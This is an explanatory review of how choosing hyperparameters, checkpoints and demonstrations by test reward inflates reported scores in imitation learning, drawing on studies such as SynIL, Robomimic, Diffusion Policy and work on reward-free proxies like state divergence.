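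Two papers on reinforcement learning show how widely results can vary across seeds. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), identical setups had success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, although their training statistics looked similar. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studied learning from recorded data, found a mean variance across seeds of only 0.001 to 0.006, or a standard deviation of 3 to 8 percentage points, and described it as small. This variation may be harmless when comparing averages over several seeds, but the best of 30 equally good options would still appear to gain 6 to 16 points by chance.

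Rollout noise can be enough to explain an apparent difference between seeds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports final success rates of 82.5%, 85% and 92.5% for three seeds on a task of picking up and placing a cylinder, with 40 trials each. The average gap between the best and worst of three equally good policies would be about nine points, and the observed gap is ten. On a cube-stacking task, all three seeds reached 100%.

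Few published comparisons are large enough to rule out such noise. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts, and that distinguishing two policies that differ by 20 points takes 57 matched pairs of trials. The survey also quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), cites an audit that found many claimed improvements on the LIBERO robot benchmark were not statistically significant.

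### Removing several demonstrations at once

The researcher might remove the three demonstrations whose individual removals looked best. With one run each, their apparent gains would add up to about 1,082 on average. Only 14% of that is real, so she should expect a gain of about 149, even if the true effects add together.

The true effects of removing demonstrations may not add together. Suppose demonstrations 8 and 21 are the only ones that show the walker slowly recovering from a forward tilt. Removing either one makes the policy a little faster, and the other still teaches the recovery, but removing both produces a walker that falls the first time it tilts forward. Conversely, if two demonstrations contain the same bad habit, removing one may change little because the policy still learns the habit from the other, while removing both would help a lot. Leave-one-out removal measures each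 demonstration with the other 29 in place, so it cannot detect either situation.

She could instead train on all 4,060 possible sets with three demonstrations removed, which would take interactions into account. But comparing more sets also increases the gain expected from chance. By Chen and Tyler's approximation, the expected maximum of 4,060 draws is about 3.6 standard deviations, so with one run per set and no true effects, the best set would appear to gain about 720.

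### Using the same test again and again

Researchers rarely stop after one search. They look at the scores, adjust something and test again, and each round can fit their choices more closely to chance features of the test.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied this with classifiers on an artificial problem, so that they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned each classifier's hyperparameters to minimise its cross-validation error, which is measured by training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation. The cross-validation error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then rose. Selecting on a noisy measurement can therefore produce a worse model than stopping earlier would have, as well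 as an inflated score.

Tuning more hyperparameters makes it easier to find settings that score well by chance. On a heart dataset with 13 input features, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale setting for all the features to a version with a separate setting for each. The more flexible version had a better tuning score, but its error on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one.

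Cawley and Talbot also measured how much a common shortcut lowers the reported error. Some researchers choose hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. The careful alternative repeats the choice within each round, using only that round's training data. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. These reductions are small compared with the 14% in the walker example, but the differences between competing methods were also small. On the breast cancer benchmark, the shortcut lowered the error by 1.19 points, while three rival classifiers evaluated the careful way were within 0.22 points of each other. They recommend treating selection as part of training and repeating it in every trial.

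A test set can mislead even if the researcher uses it only to check ideas that came from other data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data because it combined many small chance correlations that were also present in that data.

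Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, and the analyst can query the held-out data only through it. For each query, it compares the averages on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. With Thresholdout, the analyst in the random-label experiment no longer overfitted the held-out data.

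Dwork and colleagues also give a bound based on how much the analyst has learned from earlier tests. If the earlier results can be written in k bits, the probability that the next result is misleading rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Choosing one of 30 removals gives a factor of 30, and a second such choice, made after seeing the first result, raises the factor to 900.

Even a comparison of two policies can reuse test results. If an experimenter runs ten rollouts of each, sees no clear winner and adds more until one appears, an ordinary significance test will give too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets the experimenter check after each trial and stop early without raising the false positive rate. This test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

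A simulator can generate new rollouts indefinitely, so repeated testing need not make its results less reliable in the same way. That advantage disappears if a benchmark always uses the same starting positions. Cowling tested every policy on the same ten ball placements, which makes comparisons fairer. But if someone tuned policies against those placements for long enough, the scores could rise without the arm getting any better at picking up balls elsewhere on the table.

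## How do published studies use the test reward to make choices?

The researcher with the walker is invented, but published methods sections describe searches much like hers. Some authors say that they used the test reward to choose. Others say only that they tuned for the best performance, so the reader has to infer how they measured it. We can't find an undisclosed selection by reading a paper, so every case below comes from authors who disclosed at least part of what they did.

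### A quality score tuned to match the true reward

Large collections of demonstrations often mix skilled runs with clumsy ones. In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell them apart without human labels. They start from the neuroscience finding that practised movements are highly coordinated, with joints moving together in a few recurring patterns called synergies.

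Their program scores short segments of each demonstration, 200 steps long in the walking and running tasks. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many variables with a few, finds the patterns that best reproduce the states and actions in a segment. R²ₙ is the share of the variation that the best n patterns reproduce. The synergy level ζ is the average of R²ₙ over every n from 1 to the number of dimensions, so it is close to 1 when a few patterns reproduce most of the variation.

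A robot that never moves could also get a high synergy level, so the full score ξ includes a term for the amount of movement:

ξ = log ζ + η log σ̄

Here σ̄ is an average standard deviation within the segment, and the weight η sets how much movement counts.

The value of η can change which segment ranks higher. In an invented example, a smooth, almost motionless segment has ζ = 0.95 and σ̄ = 0.1, while a less regular segment with more movement has ζ = 0.80 and σ̄ = 1. With η = 0.05, their scores are −0.17 and −0.22, so the smooth segment ranks higher. With η = 0.10, the scores are −0.28 and −0.22, so the less regular segment ranks higher. The right order depends on the task and can't be determined from the recordings alone.

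A neural network then learns to give each state-action pair a reward so that the rewards in a segment add up to roughly ξ. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm called IQL trains the policy on these rewards.

This training does not use the true reward, and the abstract calls the method "label-free". But according to the section on hyperparameters, η "was set through hand-tuning to achieve the highest correlation with the true reward", and the settings for training the policies were "hand-tuned to achieve the highest performance for each algorithm". The section does not specify the performance measure used in this tuning. In the results, performance means return or success rate.

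The table shows the results on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. The medium dataset contains runs by a moderately good agent, medium-replay mixes poor and moderate runs, and medium-expert mixes moderate and expert runs. A return of 100 is roughly expert level. The correlation is between SynIL's rewards and the true rewards.

| Recordings | Correlation | Behavioural cloning | SynIL | IQL with true reward |
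|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.95 | 42.7 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.95 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Walker2D, medium | 0.58 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.80 | 37.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.53 | 14.4 | 99.9 | 66.5 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 0.83 | 15.5 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 1.00 | 60.9 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.87 | 51.4 | 80.9 | 2.2 |
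| Walker2D, medium-expert | 0.87 | 80.0 | 108.9 | 110.7 |

SynIL beats behavioural cloning on eight of the nine datasets, with an average return of 73 against 48. The correlations are weaker evidence, because Tanaka and colleagues chose η to make them high. They are also a poor guide to the returns, since SynIL's largest gain came on the Hopper dataset with the lowest correlation, and its only loss came on another Hopper dataset where the correlation was 0.95. So tuning η for correlation may have done little to improve the final scores.

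SynIL beat IQL given the true reward on four datasets. The paper warns against concluding that synergy is a better objective than the true reward, because offline reinforcement learning is sensitive to reward scale and implementation details. IQL's score of 2.2 on one dataset suggests a problem of this kind.

The second test used Robomimic, a benchmark in which people steer a simulated robot arm by remote control. On a task that involves moving a can, SynIL succeeded in 94.0% of rollouts and behavioural cloning in 56.7%. On Square, which involves placing a nut on a rod, SynIL succeeded in 49.3% and behavioural cloning in 24.0%. IQL did worse than SynIL on both tasks, but the only reward it received was a 1 at the end of each successful demonstration.

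Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they "implicitly used true reward information" and that their way of choosing hyperparameters is not yet fully reward-free. They argue that the results still show that synergy contains enough information to judge demonstrations, given suitable settings. They add that the same values worked across different tasks and robot bodies in D4RL, which suggests that the settings are not very sensitive to the task.

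This is a reasonable defence of η, which was 0.05 on both benchmarks, because a single value shared by eleven datasets cannot fit each of them closely. The Robomimic recordings contain no step-by-step reward to correlate with, so the authors may have carried η over from D4RL. In that case, the Robomimic gains would be a fair test of that one setting. But the segment length fell from 200 steps on D4RL to 20 on Robomimic, and the spacing between segments fell from 100 to 20. A user with a new robot would have to guess these values. The published results cover only η = 0.05, so they do not show how much a bad guess would hurt performance.

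### The same reward for tuning and for scoring

Tanaka and colleagues used the true reward to tune a substitute for it, while *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* used the reward directly to choose policies. In its task, two simulated robot arms must fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. The simulator returns a reward at every step, "although it is not used by the learning algorithms". But the search program described earlier did use it, to choose the hyperparameters with the highest of ten average rewards.

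The published scores follow the same rule. The experimenters trained ten policies for each algorithm and condition, and evaluated each policy at ten evenly spaced points in training, with ten rollouts at each point. In the paper's words, "the evaluation with the highest average return determines the policy's performance". They give as their reason that algorithms reach their best policies at different times, for example because one overfits or trains unstably.

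That makes the comparison fairer to an algorithm that peaks early. But a user without a reward can't tell when it peaks, so instability is a drawback for that user, and this rule hides much of it.

The rule also favors checkpoints that score well by chance. The expert's reward averaged 64 with a standard error of 0.45 over 600 demonstrations, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 per run. If a policy's rollouts varied as much, an average over ten rollouts would have a standard error of about 3.5, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 5 points better than it is. The expert's score involved no such selection, which may partly explain why five of the six algorithms scored above the expert with 200 demonstrations and no added noise.

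The paper also tests how much one result depended on tuning. The experimenters moved the chosen hyperparameters up or down by 15% and trained again. GAIL, an adversarial method, had scored 0.44 with its tuned settings, slightly above the expert's 0.40, so the tuned scores alone would have given a reader no reason to avoid it. With the altered settings, its average fell to −1.35, while the other five algorithms scored between 0.25 and 0.35 and the expert 0.29. (The experimenters standardised the two sets of scores separately.) The paper says that longer training would have helped GAIL, which already took about two days per policy.

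*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* states more precisely how much selection its numbers assume. Its results come from over 500,000 agents trained with randomly drawn settings and scored by the environment's reward. For each option, such as a particular formula for the discriminator's reward, it reports the 95th percentile of scores among agents that used it. The paper explains that this is roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. The chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so the best of them has a roughly even chance of exceeding it.

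Each agent's score in that study is the average of ten evaluations during training, so one lucky checkpoint has little effect on it. The percentile still applies to a user who can rank 13 agents by reward, but readers can see this and discount the figure.

### Settings chosen on one task and reused on others

Choosing settings by reward is easier to defend if the scores come from other tasks. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, come close to this. Their method, ROIDA, combines a few expert demonstrations with a large set of recordings of unknown quality. A discriminator estimates how expert-like each recorded action is, and the policy then minimises a loss with three parts:

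L = L_expert + α L_selected + β L_value

L_expert is the ordinary imitation loss on the expert demonstrations, and L_selected is a weighted imitation loss on the other recorded actions that look expert enough. L_value steers the policy towards states where the discriminator's estimates are high. None of the three losses includes the true reward, which the learner cannot access under the paper's problem statement.

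The weights α and β still have to come from somewhere. An appendix explains that Ghosh and colleagues varied both between 0.001 and 1 on a single version of the Hopper task. In this version, the learner had five expert runs, and another five were hidden among 1,000 random ones. Based on performance there, they chose 0.01 for both weights "across all setups". (The program then rescales the two terms during training.)

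They tested ROIDA on eight tasks, each with three mixtures of recordings, and report that it did best in 21 of the 24 cases. Without the three Hopper cases, it still did best in 18 of 21. Some margins were large. On a task where a robot hand moves a ball, with no expert runs among the extra recordings, ROIDA scored 59.7 and the runner-up 35.1. Tuning α and β on Hopper can't have fitted them to the peculiarities of the ball task.

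Ghosh and colleagues fixed the assumed share of expert data among the extra recordings at 0.5, because a user would not know the true share. They kept this value even though 0.3 raised the average Hopper score from 86.6 to 89.9. They also report the average of the last ten evaluations over five seeds, rather than picking out the best checkpoint.

The test reward could still influence ROIDA indirectly. ROIDA takes most of its network design and other settings from DWBC, an earlier method that is also its closest competitor in the comparison. If DWBC tuned those settings by reward on the same tasks, ROIDA inherited the benefit. Tracing every inherited setting to its origin would be difficult, and few papers could claim to be free of this influence.

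Reuse can also fail when the demonstrations come from a different source. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that one formula for the discriminator's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents and another worked best with demonstrations from people. Someone who chose the formula by test reward using the usual agent demonstrations would have picked the wrong one for human demonstrations.

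### How much does the choice of checkpoint add?

The effect of selection is easiest to measure for checkpoints, because some papers report scores under more than one selection rule. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced Robomimic in 2021, is one of them. It trained policies that learned from exact object positions for 2,000 rounds of 100 updates each, and evaluated them with 50 rollouts after every 50 rounds. According to its methods section, it reports "the maximum success rate" over training, averaged over three seeds. Each run's score is therefore the best of 40 checkpoints and takes 2,000 rollouts to find.

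The paper acknowledges that selecting checkpoints this way isn't feasible on real robots. It compares the best checkpoint with two that a user could identify without any rollouts, the last one and the one with the lowest validation loss. Their success rates were 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's, in relative terms. The earlier figures for Square and Transport, where the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss were almost useless, come from this comparison.

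Some of the difference comes from luck in the evaluations. If all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 80% and each had its own 50 random rollouts, the highest score would average about 91%. Luck of this size could explain the smaller drops, but not those near 100%.

For its experiments on a physical arm, the same study used the final checkpoint, kept the settings from simulation and ran 30 rollouts per task. The arm lifted a cube in 96.7% of rollouts and moved a can in 73.3%. It assembled a frame and hung a tool on it in 3.3%, compared with 67.3% for the corresponding task in simulation. The physical task is also harder in other ways, so it is unclear how much of this drop comes from no longer choosing the checkpoint.

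*Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, gives two scores for each algorithm, one for the best checkpoint and one averaged over the last ten. The average is a fair guide to what users can expect if they train for the planned time and keep the final policy. The table shows some of the Robomimic results for policies that receive exact object positions. LSTM-GMM is behavioural cloning with a memory of earlier steps, and the Diffusion Policy scores are for the convolutional version. "Skilled" demonstrations came from one experienced operator, and "mixed" demonstrations came from six operators of varying skill.

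| Task | LSTM-GMM, best | LSTM-GMM, last ten | Gap | Diffusion Policy, best | Diffusion Policy, last ten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, mixed | 100% | 81% | 19 | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| Square, mixed | 86% | 59% | 27 | 97% | 82% | 15 |
| Transport, skilled | 76% | 47% | 29 | 94% | 82% | 12 |
| Transport, mixed | 62% | 20% | 42 | 68% | 46% | 22 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 67% | 31% | 36 | 50% | 30% | 20 |

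Across all nine Robomimic datasets, the gap averages 22 percentage points for LSTM-GMM and 10 for Diffusion Policy. For policies that work from camera images, it averages 16 and 8 points, respectively.

These gaps again combine luck with real differences between checkpoints. According to a footnote, a bug reduced the number of starting positions from 50 to 22, which makes each evaluation noisier. For LSTM-GMM on Transport with mixed operators, training was long enough for 90 checkpoints. If each had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 43% by chance. The reported 62% is well above that, so some checkpoints probably were better than the later ones, but identifying them requires measuring success.

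The choice of rule also changes the comparison between methods. Averaged over the nine datasets, Diffusion Policy leads LSTM-GMM by about 3 points on the best checkpoints and by 14 points on the last ten. On Tool Hang, LSTM-GMM leads by 17 points on the best checkpoint but by only 1 point on the last ten. Reporting the best checkpoint shrinks Diffusion Policy's average lead because LSTM-GMM's success varied more during training. Selection by test reward can therefore help a less stable baseline more than the method that a paper proposes.

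*Diffusion Policy* makes a similar criticism of implicit behavioural cloning, an earlier method whose developers evaluated every checkpoint and reported the best. It points out that doing this on physical hardware would mean testing many policies just to choose one. Its own comparison still uses measured success to choose how each method commands the robot, but the paper states this openly and applies the same rule to every method.

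Scores are harder to compare across papers when the rules differ. On the can task with mixed operators, plain behavioural cloning scored 86.0% in the 2021 Robomimic study and 56.7% in the SynIL paper. On Square, it scored 52.7% in the older study, higher than SynIL's own 49.3%. This doesn't show that SynIL fails to improve on cloning, because the older figures are for the best checkpoints and the training lengths also differed. But comparing SynIL's scores with the older baseline would give the wrong impression of how much SynIL adds.

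### Has practice changed since 2023?

Recent papers don't follow a common rule. *OneDemo*, the 2026 basketball study, reports the best checkpoint's scores after reinforcement learning. Cowling (2026) fixed the training length for each type of policy in advance, tested final checkpoints on the physical arm, and scored the 700 intermediate checkpoints only offline.

Those offline scores show why researchers are reluctant to choose checkpoints by validation loss. For two types of policy, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, for every amount of data. Following the usual rule of stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have meant keeping the least trained checkpoint every time. The loss then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value, while the error in the actions the policies produced stayed about level or fell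 by up to 29%. For these policies, the loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, which is not the same as choosing a good action.

*RACE* addresses this problem with a score that ranks checkpoints without rollouts. The score ignores departures from the expert's action that are no larger than the differences between expert actions in similar states. It also gives less weight to everything after a serious departure, since by then the real robot would probably be somewhere else. On eight simulated tasks with 12 checkpoints per run, this score ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of cases, compared with 31% for validation loss and none for the squared error of the actions. The uncertainty intervals are wide, at 23% to 65% for *RACE* and 12% to 53% for validation loss.

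The test reward can influence even a score like this. The paper justifies scoring several predicted actions in each state, instead of one, by saying that this made the ranking of checkpoints more accurate, which can only be checked against measured success. As with SynIL's η, the user needs no reward to compute the score, but the developers needed one to design it. This is less of a concern if the design then works unchanged on new tasks, and *RACE* does report rankings that agree with success on real robots.

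These papers are too few to show a trend. There seems to be no census of how imitation learning papers chose their settings and checkpoints, so the share that relied on the test reward is unknown, as is whether that share has fallen. Hussenot and colleagues call the practice common but don't give a percentage. A census based on methods sections would tend to undercount it, because some papers may not mention tuning at all, and a phrase like "hand-tuned to achieve the highest performance" leaves unclear which measure guided the tuning.

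## What happens to the results when selection is done without the reward?

Hussenot and colleagues trained thousands of imitation agents with different settings, chose among them using signals that need no reward function, and measured the true return of each chosen agent. The difference between these returns and those of agents chosen by reward indicates how much the usual practice inflates scores.

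### An experiment with simulated users

The study covered behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). Like adversarial imitation, PWIL trains the agent in the simulator by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use a discriminator. It bases the reward on how far the agent's state-action pairs are from the expert's.

Five of the nine simulated tasks were locomotion tasks from Gym, including the walker. The other four came from the Adroit suite, in which a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door, hammers in a nail or moves an object to a target. The agents learned from 11 demonstrations in each locomotion task and 20 in each hand task.

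Hussenot and colleagues trained 500 agents for each algorithm and task, or 13,500 in all. For each selection signal, they then simulated 100 users with smaller budgets. Each user received 25 of the 100 hyperparameter combinations at random and kept the agent that did best on that signal. The user's result was that agent's true return, scaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the expert's average. In a second version, users could also pick any of 20 checkpoints from each run, so they chose among 500 policies.

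### Four signals that need no reward

The simplest signal is action error, which needs only the recordings.

State divergence compares the states that the policy visits with the states in the demonstrations. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one collection of states into the other:

W = min Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

Here xᵢ is a state from the policy's rollouts, yⱼ is a state from the demonstrations, and pᵢⱼ is the share of the total that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. If an expert walks at 2 m/s half the time and 4 m/s the other half, a policy that always walks at 3 m/s has the right average speed, but its divergence in speed is 1 because every state has to move by 1. A policy that walks at 4 m/s for the first half and 2 m/s for the second has a divergence of 0, because the measure ignores the order of the states. To compute the divergence, the user has to run the policy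 and record the full state at each step.

Random network distillation estimates whether the policy stays in states like those in the demonstrations. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrated states. The second network should match the first closely on similar states and poorly elsewhere. In their appendix, Hussenot and colleagues define the score of a state s as exp(−‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖), where f is the fixed network and f̂ is the trained one, so a perfect match scores 1. A policy could score well by staying in a small part of the demonstrated region. For example, a walker that stood still in a posture from the demonstrations might get a high score, but its state divergence would be large because the expert spends most of the time walking.

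The last signal is the return under the learned reward, which adversarial imitation and PWIL compute during training. (Behavioural cloning doesn't learn a reward.) These returns are hard to compare between agents. Hussenot and colleagues varied the reward between ln D, −ln(1 − D) and the sum of the two, where D is the discriminator's output. Suppose three walkers, each trained with a different one of these rewards, behave identically, and D is 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps. Their learned returns would be about −693, 693 and 0. The discriminator also changes during training, so even two checkpoints from the same run are scored with different rewards. In tasks where a fall ends the run, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found signs that agents trained on an always-positive reward like −ln(1 − D) were learning largely to survive longer rather than to imitate the expert.

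### Results on the two suites

State divergence was the best substitute for the reward with all three algorithms. When it was used to choose the algorithm as well as the settings, the average return was similar to the expert's on both suites. A user with no reward function could therefore have obtained policies that performed these tasks well.

Selecting by action error did worse, although it reached at least 75% of the expert's return for some combinations of algorithm and task. Selecting by the learned return usually did worse than selecting by action error. Random network distillation worked well on the locomotion tasks but not on the hand tasks, possibly because the hand tasks start from more varied states.

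On the hand tasks, all three algorithms scored far lower when their settings were selected using a proxy metric instead of the true return. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that selecting by true return, the usual practice, can significantly overestimate how well an algorithm performs when no reward function is available. They show the average scores only as bars, without printed values, so the paper gives no exact figure for the inflation.

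The good and bad results can both be true. Some of the scores selected by reward were well above expert level, so an algorithm's score could drop a lot without reward-based selection and still match the expert's. A user who can choose among three algorithms may also be able to avoid one that fails on a particular task.

Action error was a poor measure for choosing the algorithm. Users who relied on it did about as well as users who had only behavioural cloning, even when another algorithm was better. Behavioural cloning minimises action error directly, so it tends to score best on that measure. Users who chose by state divergence came close to the results of the best algorithm, although that measure could similarly favour PWIL, which minimises a related distance.

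Picking checkpoints by state divergence nearly always improved the result unless the task was almost solved. It helped PWIL most on the hand tasks. Researchers can therefore get some of the benefit of checkpoint selection in published scores without using a reward, at least in a simulator that outputs the full state.

Computing the proxies on the training demonstrations or on held-out ones made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest using all the demonstrations for training. That advice is riskier when the candidates differ in their training data. Cowling measured the loss of robot policies on 12 demonstrations that every policy had trained on. The policies trained only on those 12 fitted them almost perfectly and so had the lowest loss, but they also had the lowest success. For three types of policy, higher loss went with higher success (rank correlations between 0.51 and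 0.86).

### Can an imitator really beat the expert?

When both the settings and the checkpoint were chosen by true return, some agents did much better than the expert they were copying, including behavioural cloning on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues argue that this "should not happen", because every algorithm is trying to match the expert, and they attribute it to the selection process.

Some agents trained to copy a walker will walk a little faster than the expert, and others a little slower. Selection by return favours the faster ones, although training does not. Chance can add to the effect if the same rollouts are used both to choose a policy and to score it. With 500 equally good policies and a standard error of 5% of the expert's return, the top-scoring policy would appear better than it is by about 15% of the expert's return.

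An imitator could also beat the expert for a legitimate reason, such as averaging out random variation in the expert's actions. Transferring settings between tasks helps to separate these explanations. Behavioural cloning scored 1.24 on the hammering task with settings chosen by the return on that task. It still averaged 1.07 with settings chosen on each of the other eight tasks, so some of its advantage over the expert doesn't depend on selection by the hammering task's reward. By contrast, PWIL scored 1.32 on the humanoid task with settings chosen on that task, but averaged only 0.58 with settings from the others.

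### Settings borrowed from other tasks

Hussenot and colleagues also simulated users who borrow settings from a task with a reward function. They chose the settings with the highest true return on one task and tested them on another. They used state divergence to choose the checkpoint in every case. The table shows averages over the results they report for each pair of tasks.

| Tested on | Settings chosen on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
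|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tasks | The same task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Hand tasks | Another hand task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Hand tasks | A locomotion task | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Locomotion tasks | The same task | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Locomotion tasks | Another locomotion task | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Locomotion tasks | A hand task | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

When settings chosen on one task were used on another, scores fell by an average of 27% for behavioural cloning, 37% for PWIL and 47% for adversarial imitation across all pairs of different tasks. Hussenot and colleagues had expected behavioural cloning to transfer best because it is the simplest of the three methods.

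Scores also depend on which task the settings were chosen on. On the walker, adversarial imitation scored 1.01 with settings chosen on the walker, 0.84 with settings from a four-legged robot and 0.54 with settings from the one-legged Hopper. On the hardest hand task, moving an object to a target, it scored 0.58 with settings chosen on that task and between 0.02 and 0.37 with settings from other tasks.

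In the printed results, settings for behavioural cloning transferred well from locomotion to hand tasks but badly in the other direction. The paper's text describes the opposite pattern, so one of the two must contain a mistake. For the other two algorithms, settings chosen on hand tasks worked about as well on locomotion tasks as settings chosen on other locomotion tasks.

Users got better results when they chose settings by average return over several other tasks. But even when they used every other task in the suite, they did worse than users who chose settings by state divergence on the target task. Hussenot and colleagues suggest this may be because the best settings differ between tasks, or because the same settings give different results when training is repeated. If results do vary between training runs, some of the apparent loss comes from lucky scores for settings chosen and tested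 on the same task.

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution. A new method called SiMPLe outperformed Rainbow, an algorithm for playing Atari games, when agents were limited to 100,000 actions. Other researchers then re-tuned Rainbow's settings for this shorter training, and Rainbow outperformed SiMPLe without any change to the algorithm itself.

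Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose a score for how badly a hyperparameter transfers. For each value of the hyperparameter, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank across conditions and divide by the number of values minus one, then average the results over all the values. If three learning rates rank 1, 2 and 3 on one game and 3, 2 and 1 on another, the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. They applied the score to 12 hyperparameters, using 108,000 training runs. Someone without a reward function can't re-tune, so a similar score for imitation learning would help them judge which published settings are safe to copy.

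### The limits of state divergence

State divergence requires full information about the state. The walker's simulator provides this as 17 numbers, but a physical robot may have only camera images. Hussenot and colleagues point out that existing methods can turn images into vectors, which would make distances computable, but they did not test this. Joint positions are easier to record on a physical arm and would be enough to detect an arm that never moves, but not to tell whether the ball landed in the basket.

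The user also has to run every candidate. Hussenot and colleagues used ten rollouts per policy to measure state divergence. At that rate, choosing among 25 final policies takes 250 rollouts, and choosing among 500 checkpoints takes 5,000, which is more than five times the number in Cowling's whole study.

Most of the demonstrations were machine-made, including all those for the locomotion tasks. People's demonstrations are often less consistent, so these results may not apply to them. The size of the loss also depends on the settings users had to choose from. The search for behavioural cloning included networks with anywhere from 16 to 256 units per layer. A user who starts from settings that have worked well before has fewer bad candidates to avoid, although those settings may have been tuned by reward.

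Hussenot and colleagues selected hyperparameters, and their best proxy, state divergence from the full set of demonstrations, would be a poor guide to which demonstrations to remove. Suppose the expert stumbles in demonstration 17 of the walker example. A policy that sometimes stumbles matches the full set better than one that never does, so the proxy could favour keeping demonstration 17 even if removing it would produce a better walker. They leave the design of proxies for flawed demonstrations as an open question.

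### Choosing a policy without running it

Offline reinforcement learning has a closely related problem. Its recordings include rewards, but the user can't run the candidate policies to compare them. The usual approach is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a candidate policy's return from recordings of other policies.

One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. A run's weight is the product of the weights for its steps, and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of standard estimators can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the recorded policy to take each action in a 1,000-step run, that run gets a weight of about 21,000, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

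Fitted Q evaluation instead trains a network to predict the return that the candidate policy would earn after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the candidate's action there, and γ is a discount factor. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ranking policies by their predicted return from the starting states worked well on various simulated tasks, if the learning algorithm kept policies close to the recorded behaviour. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a separate benchmark in which fitted Q evaluation was also the most effective method. This method cannot be used in imitation learning because the recordings contain no r.

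The network that predicts the return also has hyperparameters, and the 2020 paper left open how to choose them. According to *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022), there is no apparent reason for this second selection problem to be easier than the first. Most papers in the field avoided the question and reported results for the best settings, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023).

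### Recent proxies for robot policies

Several papers from 2026 try to rank robot policies without running them. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures action error only during the parts of a demonstration where precision matters, such as a grasp. A video-capable AI agent marks these parts in each recording. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between this error and success was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for ordinary action error was −0.61.

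The difference was largest among five policies trained on different amounts of data. Ranking them by ordinary error almost exactly reversed their order by success rate, and the policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the best policy. Choosing by the error from the critical parts selected the best policy. Five policies are too few to establish a general pattern, and on Cowling's arm, ordinary error did fall as more data raised the success rate.

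*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) tested 67 measures on held-out recordings as proxies for success. None worked for comparing different types of policy. Five predicted success for one type of policy on one insertion task, and all five mostly measured how smoothly the policy's predictions changed from frame to frame. The study corrected for multiple testing, because picking the measure that correlates best with success out of 67 is subject to the same selection bias as picking the best policy.

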